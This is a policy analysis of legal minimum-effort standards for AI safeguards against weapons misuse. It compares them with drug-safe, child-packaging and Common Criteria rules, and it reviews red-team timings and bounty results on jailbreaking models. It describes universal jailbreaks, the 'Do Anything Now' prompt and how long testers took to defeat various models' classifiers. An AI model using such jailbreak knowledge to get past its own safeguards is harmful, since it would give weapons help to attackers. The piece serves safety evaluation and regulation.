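# Legal minimums for how hard an AI model's safeguards must be to defeat

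## What a minimum-effort rule for AI safeguards would have to specify

The most capable large language models can give useful help with biology, chemistry and computer security to someone planning an attack. Developers add safeguards, meaning any measures to stop a model from giving prohibited help, but skilled attackers can often get around them. A law that only required safeguards would therefore leave open how good they have to be. One possible solution is a minimum-effort rule, which would require developers to make safeguards hard enough that an attacker would need at least a stated amount of time, money, computation or skill to defeat them.

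### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's own computers, and customers exchange text with it without ever holding a copy. The developer can therefore add safeguards at several points, starting with training. Developers can strip dangerous material from the data a model learns from. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this under "capability limitation". Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers, which are separate models that screen the customer's message, the draft answer or the main model's internal signals and block anything they classify as prohibited. Account monitoring can catch a customer who repeatedly tests the safeguards, and access checks reserve the more permissive versions for people whose identity and purpose the developer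 has verified.

Security engineers call this stacking defence-in-depth. A harmful request has to get past every layer, so one faulty layer doesn't necessarily let it through. Stacking helps, but the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around half when they had ten attempts. Developers could tighten every layer further, but their models would then block more legitimate requests, a problem known as over-refusal. Anthropic accepted some over-refusal when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious settings, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

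### Jailbreaks, and why effort is the thing to measure

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. CNAS's example is "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users shared in ChatGPT's early days. Attaching it to a harmful question got ChatGPT to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Because the block worked on almost any question, it was a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that defeats the safeguards across most prohibited requests. A non-universal jailbreak works on only one request or a handful. The difference matters a great deal for weapons because someone trying to build one has dozens of questions, and they can use a universal jailbreak to get them all answered and then share it with others.

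The share of requests that counts as "most" is a convention. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sets the cut-off at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. A statute that used the word "universal" without a cut-off would let whoever ran the test choose one.

CNAS holds that every model can be broken in principle, because a model learns the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer from examples, and only approximates it. In practice, the effort required varies widely. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic's defences of January 2026 had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat safeguards) without anyone finding a universal jailbreak.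 Both systems can be broken in principle, but they differ in how much work it takes.

Older branches of security call the effort needed to defeat a safeguard its work factor, and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this measure to test language models. In its example, someone asks two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. The usual statistic, the attack success rate within a fixed number of tries, is 100% for both if at least ten tries are allowed.

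### Seven blanks to fill

In one sentence, the proposal is that a developer may offer a model only if a stated kind of attacker would need at least a stated effort to get a stated kind of prohibited help from it. Here is an invented version: *a skilled two-person team with ordinary paid access must have less than a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 40 hours.* It sounds complete. A drafter would have to fix seven things, and it settles only the first four:

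1. The prohibited outcome: a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.
2. The attacker: two skilled people with the access any paying customer has.
3. The unit of effort: hours of work by the pair.
4. The minimum amount: 40 hours, with a chance of success below 10%.
5. The statistical confidence with which an assessor must establish that 10%.
6. The assessor.
7. The consequence of failing.

Suppose the drafter fills the remaining blanks with 95% confidence, a government testing institute, and a bar on release until the model passes. The drafter could still change any of the seven choices, and most changes would greatly change the threshold for passing.

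**Outcome.** The rule would be harder to pass if it counted any jailbreak instead of only a universal one. The testers of Anthropic's January defences found no universal jailbreak but did find non-universal ones, so the result would depend on how often a pair finds one of those within 40 hours. The type of harm tested also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so lasting 40 hours on biology is little evidence that a model would last 40 hours on cyberattacks.

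**Attacker.** Companies already specify assumed attackers in their risk policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares these policies, shows that Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to people with undergraduate science or engineering degrees, and its upper one to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". On the two weaker models in FAR.AI's tests, attacks that experts composed produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random combinations of the same components. A rule that safeguards must take at least 40 hours to defeat would therefore be much easier to meet if the assumed attackers were novices rather than specialists.

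The rule would also have to define "ordinary paid access". *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that a developer may sell one model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, and calls for a separate report on each major configuration. It also says that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. If the developer exempts the testers' accounts from bans, the 40 hours of testing measure the model and its filters but not the bans a real attacker would face.

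**Unit.** Hours are easy to understand but hard to compare, since a pair running thousands of automated attempts overnight does far more in 40 hours than a pair typing by hand. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs, because the total does not depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy or money. This count shows differences in effort that a success rate alone does not. When they attacked three sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, an attack that requires access to the model's parameters took about 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Attacks from ready-made templates, which need little computation, took only 2.8 times as much, and their success rate within ten tries fell only from 99% to 94%.

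Attackers will use the easiest attack that works, so a legal minimum has to apply to that attack. Making a harder attack twenty times more difficult may add no protection. Measuring effort only in computation leaves out the days a person spends thinking. A rule that sets a minimum number of hours for an attacker with a capped computing budget would probably work better than one that uses either unit alone.

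**Amount.** AISI took six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a four-hour floor might have let the model through. A 40-hour floor probably would not have, although AISI's specialists may well be stronger than the pair in the rule. Limiting that pair to a 10% chance of success in 40 hours also gives less protection than it seems to. If ten pairs try independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and one success is enough once the finder shares it. A single pair reaches the same 65% after 400 hours if its chance of success is the same in every hour. On that assumption, a break would take about 380 hours on average under this hypothetical rule. Real attackers learn as they go, so the true average could be lower.

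**Confidence.** Of the terms a rule must specify, drafters seem most likely to overlook the confidence level, which determines how much testing is needed. If *n* independent pairs each spend 40 hours and all fail, the highest chance of success *p* still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For one pair, *p* is 95%, so a single failed attempt is almost no evidence that the safeguards are hard to defeat. Getting *p* below 10% takes 29 pairs and 2,320 person-hours. If one pair succeeds, the assessor needs 46 pairs in all to reach the same conclusion. If the law sets the limit at 1% instead of 10%, the assessor needs 299 pairs without a success.

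If Anthropic's 1,700 hours are treated as person-hours and split into independent blocks of 80, they make 21 blocks, which support a bound of about 13%. A defence that nobody broke universally would therefore still fail the invented rule, simply because it had not been tested enough.

**Assessor.** The measured time to break a safeguard depends on the testers' skill, so a developer that hires mediocre testers will record a long time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, complains in its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies currently often define the scope of outside tests themselves and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings. A law that lets developers choose the testers also gives them some control over what counts as "skilled".

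The rule would also have to specify what happens when someone breaks the safeguards of a model that passed. CNAS lists responses that run from patching the jailbreak, through restricting access to users with a verified identity, to cutting off the public altogether. Suppose a model passes and goes on sale, and a pair of strangers then breaks it in 30 hours. If the true chance of that is just under 10%, nearly one pair in ten will succeed, so a single break does not show that the model was below the legal minimum. A law that withdrew the model on the first such report would in effect lower the permitted chance from 10% to zero. Requiring a retest would fit the rule better, perhaps with temporary limits on access.

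### Three other rules that look similar

A model could refuse every plainly worded harmful request, and its developer could have followed all the good practice it could find, but the model would still fail the 40-hour rule if skilled pairs with ordinary access routinely broke its safeguards within six hours. Whether it would also fail the neighbouring rules depends on each rule's criteria.

Nearly every model would fail a rule that banned any successful jailbreak, including a model whose only known weakness is one narrow trick that took experts months to find. Such a rule would require safeguards that no amount of effort could defeat. The closest real case is the US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak of disputed severity.

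The model would get a perfect score under a rule that required a certain refusal rate on plain requests. Such a rule tests how a model treats people who ask openly, and "Do Anything Now" showed that this can reveal little about how it treats people who don't. Better test sets narrow the gap. BioTIER, which SecureBio describes, checks whether a model still declines dangerous biology requests after heavy rewording and still answers harmless ones. But a refusal rate doesn't measure how much effort an attacker would need to get the refused requests answered.

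A model with weak safeguards would probably also pass under a duty to take reasonable care, since the duty concerns the developer's conduct. A court would ask whether the company did what a careful company would have done, and careful companies sometimes ship weak safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators in September 2026 wanted a duty of this type, together with a power to block unsafe models. A minimum-effort rule and a duty of care can work together, because a measured 40 hours to defeat the safeguards would be decent evidence of care, and six hours would be decent evidence against it.

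### Who has asked for a floor

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes closest to a minimum-effort rule. It names a set of easily available attacks that leading models ought to withstand, using defences that competitors already run, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. FAR.AI also estimates the dollar cost of breaking a model's safeguards, but the standard sets no minimum for that cost. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* that this is because defining the right level of robustness is complex, while asking everyone to adopt known defences is much more straightforward.

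Other proposals are further from a minimum-effort rule. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that defenders should aim at "raising the adversarial cost floor" until it deters realistic attackers, but they present this as a research goal, not a legal requirement. GovAI wants developers to report how easily their safeguards can be defeated, and sketches "safeguard levels" that would rate a deployment against different kinds of attacker. Adding a number of hours to each level would bring the scheme very close to a minimum-effort rule. CNAS prefers a response graded to the severity of each jailbreak. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that is triggered by harm and makes no reference to attacker effort. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in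 damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

A search of news reports, websites and research papers up to early December 2026 found no jurisdiction that sets a numerical minimum in law for the effort needed to defeat an AI model's safeguards. The search did not cover the texts of statutes and bills, the EU's code of practice or China's technical standards, so such a minimum may still exist.

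In the United States, Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three bills on frontier AI as serious as of 4 December, and they differ over who would do the assessment. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. A fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but that figure does not measure how long an attacker would have to work.

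The SAFE AI Act looks like the most likely route to a minimum-effort rule. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, but no figure for attacker effort. However, models would have to meet government safety standards, and a regulator could write the seven parts into those. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

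## Laws outside AI that already set a minimum effort for an attacker

A regulator who set a minimum attacker effort in AI safety standards would have precedents to copy. A US rule from 1971 sets how many minutes a drug safe must resist burglary. Another US rule requires small children to try to open medicine bottles in timed tests. The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products, assign points to the effort an attack requires, and the EU has based a certification scheme on the standard.

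### Drug safes

In the United States, companies that make or distribute the most tightly controlled drugs (Schedules I and II) must keep them in a safe, a steel cabinet or a vault. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* (2002) sets four minimums for a safe or cabinet, and the same four for the door of a modern vault:

- 10 man-minutes against forced entry
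- 30 man-minutes against surreptitious entry
- 20 man-hours against lock manipulation
- 20 man-hours against radiological techniques, such as X-raying the lock

A man-minute is one person's work for one minute, so two burglars working side by side use up the first allowance in five minutes.

The 20-hour figure is 120 times the ten-minute one. A safe has to hold out for only ten minutes against a burglar who doesn't mind noise. The longer figures probably exist because someone working quietly on a lock could go unnoticed all weekend. To back up the ten minutes, the rule also requires an alarm that alerts a security company, the police or a round-the-clock control station. This applies to vaults built since September 1971, and to safes if the quantity and type of drugs call for it. The owner also has to bolt or cement down any safe lighter than 750 pounds, because a burglar could otherwise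 take it away and work on it for as long as he liked.

An AI rule could copy this structure by setting a low minimum for attacks that account monitoring would probably catch and a high minimum for attacks it would miss. The low minimum would protect people only if the developer's staff responded to alerts quickly.

Of the seven things a drafter has to fix, the drug rule sets the outcome, the unit and the amount. It does not describe the burglar's skill or tools, or set a confidence level. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) is the assessor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security requirements generally*, every company the DEA registers must have effective controls against theft, and the agency judges those controls against the storage rules. It also considers the whole site, including the quantity of drugs and how well the company controls its keys (Code of Federal Regulations,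 2014), so a good safe counts towards registration but does not guarantee it. The storage rule has no procedure for new attacks. If someone invented a faster cutting tool, safes already in use could drop below ten minutes and the rule would not require a retest.

The minimums also vary with the danger. Less tightly controlled drugs can go in a wire cage with an alarm. Practitioners such as doctors need only a "securely locked, substantially constructed cabinet" even for Schedule I drugs, according to eCFR's *Physical security controls for practitioners*. That requirement doesn't specify how many minutes the cabinet must resist a break-in. But practitioners who hold carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, need the equivalent of a government Class V security container, according to FindLaw's *Physical security controls for practitioners*.

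### Child-resistant packaging

The packaging rule defines the attacker much more exactly. *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses groups of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months as the attackers. A tester seats two children somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school, hands each a package and asks them to open it. For five minutes they may bang it, pry at it and watch each other. The tester then opens another package in front of them without explaining how. If they haven't used their teeth, the tester tells them they can, and they get five more minutes.

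A child who opens the package or reaches the contents counts as a failure. For pills in individual blisters, where one pill is usually harmless, the child has to reach either a dose that could seriously harm a 25-pound child or more than eight units, whichever is lower. A drafter choosing between "any jailbreak" and "a universal jailbreak" faces a similar choice about what counts as a failure.

A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) sets the pass marks. For ordinary closures, at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. Testers can stop early if the result is clear. With the first 50 children, a package passes if at most three open it in the first five minutes and at most five in the full ten. It fails if 11 or more open it in the first five minutes, or 15 or more in the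 full ten. If the result is in between, testers add another 50 children at a time, up to a total of 200. The limits are then 30 and 40 openings, or 15% and 20% of the children.

The early limits are stricter because results from fewer children are less certain. If one child in five could open a package, it would have only about a 5% chance of meeting the ten-minute limit with the first 50 children, so an early pass gives roughly 95% confidence that fewer than one in five could open it. A single test of 200 children with the final limit would pass the same package about half the time. The regulator can require this much testing because it takes little time. Fifty children trying for ten minutes each spend about eight hours in total, whereas the hypothetical 40-hour rule for AI needed 2,320 hours from skilled people.

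A manufacturer can rely on its own test results. The rule only recommends sending summaries to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which also has contractors test packages. Berlin Packaging's supplier guide, *Why Is 16 CFR 1700.20 Important?*, says manufacturers and importers also need a General Certificate of Conformity. Products the rule covers normally can't be sold unless their packaging passes. One exception is that a pharmacist may use an ordinary bottle if the patient or the prescribing doctor asks for one. AI developers make a similar exception when they give verified professionals a more permissive model.

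The CPSC took nearly five years to amend its test. It proposed the amendments in October 1990, according to the Federal Register (1994), and published them in July 1995 as *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995). That delay is tolerable for child-resistant packaging because four-year-olds open bottles in much the same way from one generation to the next. It would be less tolerable for AI safeguards because people looking for jailbreaks change their methods in response to each new defence.

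The packaging rule also includes an adult test, which requires that at least 90% of a panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 can use the package. They get five minutes to open it, then one minute to open and properly close an identical one. Without this test, a bottle that nobody could open would pass on the child test alone, just as a model that refused everything would pass the 40-hour rule. The adult test therefore works like a limit on over-refusal. Easy caps also help protect children, because adults are more likely to use them as intended, as a comment quoted in Packaging World explains.

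Two details of the adult test would be worth copying. First, in 1995 the CPSC replaced its panel of adults aged 18 to 45 with older people, who are more likely to struggle with a stiff cap. An AI test could similarly measure over-refusal on working biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate questions look most like prohibited ones, because an average over all customers would hide the problem. Second, the tester gives two ordinary packages to adults who can't open the test package in five minutes, and excludes from the count anyone who can't open and close the ordinary ones. The result therefore measures the difficulty that the child-resistant cap adds. An AI test could likewise count only the questions that the model answers correctly with its safeguards off.

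However, meeting both tests would be harder for an AI developer than for a bottle maker. A child-resistant cap works because adults can read instructions and coordinate their hands better than small children, whereas a biologist and a would-be poisoner may have the same skills and type the same question.

### Common Criteria

Under *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for the Common Criteria standard, professional evaluators search for known weaknesses in a product, study its design at the higher evaluation levels, and then try to break it. An attack succeeds if it defeats a security function that the product claims to have. The evaluators score each successful attack on five factors and add up the points.

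The manual's example is a login protected by a number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. If the user picks only four digits, there are 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour and needs about 42 hours on average. The table below gives scores for this attack and for an illustrative jailbreak that takes one expert six hours, which is how long AISI took to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards.

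| Factor | Points available | Number lock | Six-hour jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built types) | 0 | 0 |
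| Total | | 2 | 6 |

The manual prints a total of 1 for the lock, which doesn't match its own points table, but the difference doesn't change the verdict. To pass the lowest two of the five assurance levels, a product must have no working attack that scores below 10. The minimum rises to 14, 20 and 25 for the next three levels. A product open to either attack in the table would fail at every level.

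By this standard the invented 40-hour minimum is very low, since anything from one day to a week scores a single point for time. An expert with public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer would have to spend more than six months on a jailbreak before it scored 25. Anthropic's January defences went through 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nearly ten months of full-time work for one person. If a single expert had broken them at the end of that time, the jailbreak would have scored 25. Twenty experts would finish the same 1,700 hours in just over two weeks, and their jailbreak would score only 10 if the evaluators counted calendar time. The drug rule avoids this dependence on team size by counting man-hours.

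The scores are also less precise than they look. The manual says its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. The scores estimate the effort required for the attacks the evaluators considered, but don't give the probability that another team would find an easier one.

A certification body reviews the evaluators' findings. An attack that scores above the required level doesn't block the certificate, but the evaluators record it as a residual vulnerability. Under the Swedish scheme, FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* requires them to report only residual vulnerabilities in the next category up. A product can therefore pass with a known weakness, which a ban on every jailbreak would not allow. The Common Criteria don't require anyone to seek a certificate. Where that duty exists, it comes from another law or a buyer's contract.

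The EU's scheme, EUCC, adapts the scoring to particular products. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers bank cards and similar chips. Testing a new chip takes about three person-months. Laboratories can estimate the effort that longer attacks would take, but must support the estimate with measurements or analysis. The manufacturer can dispute a score, and the certification body decides if the manufacturer and laboratory can't agree. The European Commission adopted an earlier version in January 2024, but had not yet adopted the 2025 version when ENISA published it, so that version was not yet binding.

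The scheme also has a procedure for new attacks, which the drug rule lacks. Experts keep a catalogue of attack types, and laboratories have to consider each one. When someone invents a new type, the work of inventing it counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets. After that date, the score excludes this work, so the same card can score lower in a later evaluation. An AI rule could treat published jailbreak methods the same way.

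### What happens when an attack can be copied

A burglar who opens one drug safe still faces ten man-minutes of work and another alarm at the next one, whereas a jailbreak has to be found only once. If two people spend 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and a thousand others paste it in, the work averages less than five minutes per user. A minimum modeled on the one for safes would therefore protect much less than it appears to.

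The packaging rule partly covers copied attacks. The first five minutes of its test measure whether children can work out how to open the package, and the next five measure whether they can do it after watching an adult. At least 80% must still fail over the full ten minutes. A safeguard with a universal jailbreak would do badly in such a test, because a stranger who has seen the jailbreak can usually repeat it at once. An AI rule also couldn't accept 15% or 20% of attackers succeeding, as the packaging rule does with children, because one attacker can share a jailbreak with others, while a child who opens a bottle opens only that one.

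Smart cards are a better reply to the objection. Certification bodies still certify cards even though criminals can publish attacks on them, because ENISA's method has evaluators score each attack in two parts and add the scores. "Identification" is the effort of finding the attack and writing a script for it. "Exploitation" is the effort a different attacker needs to use that script on another card. Time counts for more in exploitation, where over a month scores 8 points, compared with 5 for identification. A well-designed card can score well on exploitation because each card has different secrets, so a thief with the script may still need equipment and days of work for each one.

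The reply fails if every card contains the same master key. Once an attacker has extracted the key, the script includes it, and the evaluators generally award no exploitation points. A universal jailbreak against a hosted model is close to this case, because all customers query the same model. Suppose finding one took experts in several fields (7 points) more than four months (6) with an ordinary computer (1) and only public information. The total would be 14. The lowest band starts at 16 and the top band at 31, so the safeguards would get no rating. Adding 2 points for the computer the next user needs to paste in the jailbreak would lift them only into the lowest band.

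Hosted models do have one advantage over smart cards, because a developer can patch a hosted model for everyone at once. In a presentation, attack experts at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, call the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and note that smart cards are often hard to update, while connected devices regularly receive patches. ENISA gives credit for fast responses like these patches. An attack that takes a week is "not practical" if a bank cancels a lost card's individual keys within days, but an attack on keys that work across the whole system can be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

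But a developer can patch a jailbreak only after finding out about it. ENISA describes full sharing between attackers as a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. For AI, full sharing isn't clearly the worst case. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one working jailbreak, and if they keep it private, the developer can't patch it until monitoring detects it.

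The smart-card precedent supports a minimum-effort rule with two figures, the 40 hours for finding a jailbreak and a separate minimum for reusing one that is already public. Account bans are one way to meet the second. ENISA's method adds points when an attacker destroys many cards along the way, up to 6 for exploitation if the attack destroys more than a hundred. If each new user of a jailbreak lost a hundred accounts to bans, the safeguards would deserve similar credit.

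## Measuring in hours: the UK AI Security Institute's tests and Anthropic's bounties

A Common Criteria score estimates the effort an attack takes. Testers of AI models can measure it more directly by recording how long skilled people need to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI times its own experts, while Anthropic offers outsiders a bounty for each success and adds up the hours they all spend trying. The results range from ten minutes for one of AISI's attacks to the 1,700 hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's January 2026 defences.

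### AISI's timings

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The prohibited answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The safeguards had still improved. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert took about 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the second's, roughly a 40-fold increase. The increase partly reflects the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one, because the expert found and used an already public weakness in the first model but needed a new attack for the second. A developer whose model can be broken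 with a published attack could therefore add hours to the time AISI measures by blocking that one attack, provided the next easiest attack takes hours to invent.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says his team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards on other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Companies have put their strongest safeguards around a narrow set of biological requests, and these do little to block other harmful requests. A minimum-effort rule would therefore need a separate figure for each category of harm, because with a single figure per model, a developer could report the 5 hours without fixing the safeguards that took 10 minutes to break.

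Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. His evidence comes from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models. AISI compared each model's resistance to the competition's attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This strengthens the case for a legal minimum, because regulators can't rely on safeguards improving automatically as models do. Safeguards depend mostly on how much developers spend on them, so a law could improve them by requiring developers to spend more.

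AISI needed six hours to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a series of actions with software tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Because the six-hour measurement predates those updates, a law would have to specify whether a developer that patches its model must have it timed again.

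Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes interim results from AISI. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to agentic work, and the model sometimes completed several steps of an attack. They had not yet got the model to complete long tasks reliably. So the time needed to break Fable 5 was a few hours, a few days or longer than the test lasted, depending on what counts as a break.

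AISI warned that these times do not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models. It had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks as it went. CNAS nevertheless cites the Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 results together as evidence that jailbreaks had become easier to find, which relies on the kind of comparison AISI warned against.

### What the clock leaves out

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. One difficulty is that the times are for experts. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but gives no figure, so nobody can convert its results into a minimum for novices.

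The seven hours also exclude the work the experts had done before the test. They have attacked dozens of earlier models, know which methods worked, and have software from previous tests. Someone without that experience would first need weeks or months to acquire it. A criminal group that already had it could expect a time closer to AISI's.

Automated testing further complicates measurement in hours. AISI combined manual and automated methods on Fable 5, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. That is about 400 times the 1,700 hours in Anthropic's programme, but the two totals are hardly comparable, since a handful of engineers can run thousands of chips at once.

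Even human hours are ambiguous. AISI's seven hours are hours of expert effort, but its "two additional days" on Fable 5 could mean 16 hours of work if one person worked eight-hour days, or 64 if four people did. The 40-hour minimum in the invented rule lies between the two.

Developers sometimes help the testers too, as OpenAI did by supplying the queries for GPT-5.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's January 2026 defences, reports that outside attackers worked much more efficiently once they had sample questions and the marking scheme for the answers. A real attacker has no marking scheme and may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. But testers have to get answers to a whole list of questions that someone else chose, while a real attacker needs answers only to their own.

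These gaps matter less when the same team attacks two models with the same tools in the same month, because the hidden advantages are much the same for both. So AISI's times are probably more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the absolute effort an attack takes. A minimum-effort rule needs an absolute measure, unless it sets the minimum relative to a reference model that the same team also attacks.

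### Anthropic's 2025 bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the one type of safeguard that Anthropic's programme tests. The developers write a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, called a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate many example questions and answers, and the developers train classifiers on them. One classifier checks the customer's message, and a second can cut off the model's answer midway.

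To test a prototype of its classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, through the bounty company HackerOne. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an answer if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got all ten. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the unrestricted model would give, nobody got more than six.

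Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs, which they calibrated against the participants' own reports. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The upper bound is more than twice the lower, so a developer close to a legal minimum could pass or fail depending on how it converted logs into hours.

One report appeared to answer all ten questions. Anthropic found that a software error had let some text reach the attacker after the classifier had flagged it, and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. That makes sense in research on classifiers, but a legal test should probably count such a report, because the attacker gets the prohibited text either way.

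The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, this version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the bounty hunters had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so their failure doesn't show that the practical version was equally hard to break. Later results suggest that classifiers with a low refusal rate were breakable.

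### The January 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on four systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. The first was their own version of the 2025 design. The second replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that checks the question and answer together. The third added a first classifier that needs little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. In the fourth, the January 2026 version, the first stage uses the main model's internal signals, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced them.

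The attackers now had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack "high-risk" if, on six or more of them, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks, by Anthropic's count | Reported time to a find | Share of live queries refused | Classifier cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
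| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours (average for the 4 universal) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (the universal one) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours (average for all 5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (the only one) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in cost. The January version added less than 1% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic's earlier practical version had added about 24%, and the 2025 design in the table may have added about as much. The January version also refused only one live query in 2,000. A regulator would therefore have trouble accepting that such safeguards are too expensive or too annoying for customers, at least for a narrow range of weapons questions.

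There is weaker evidence that the January version is harder to break than its predecessors. Its rate of high-risk finds, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, is the lowest of the four, but it also faced the fewest attempts, 198,000. At the two-stage system's rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 finds on average, and at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the 2025 design's rate, they would produce at most one about 12% of the time. The results also aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes before it tested the last two systems.

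The third-to-last column also needs careful reading. The only high-risk attack on the January version took its finder 30 hours, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Those figures would be consistent with 58 people each working for 30 hours and one succeeding. A regulator could use the 30 hours to estimate how soon the luckiest or most skilled member of a crowd might break the safeguards. The 1,736 hours are closer to what a typical member would need. A rule could use either figure, but a developer would much prefer the larger one.

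### The Fable 5 bounties

For Fable 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan set realistic cyberattack tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or writing ransomware. Participants could use other software and AI models, as long as the model under attack did the main intellectual work.

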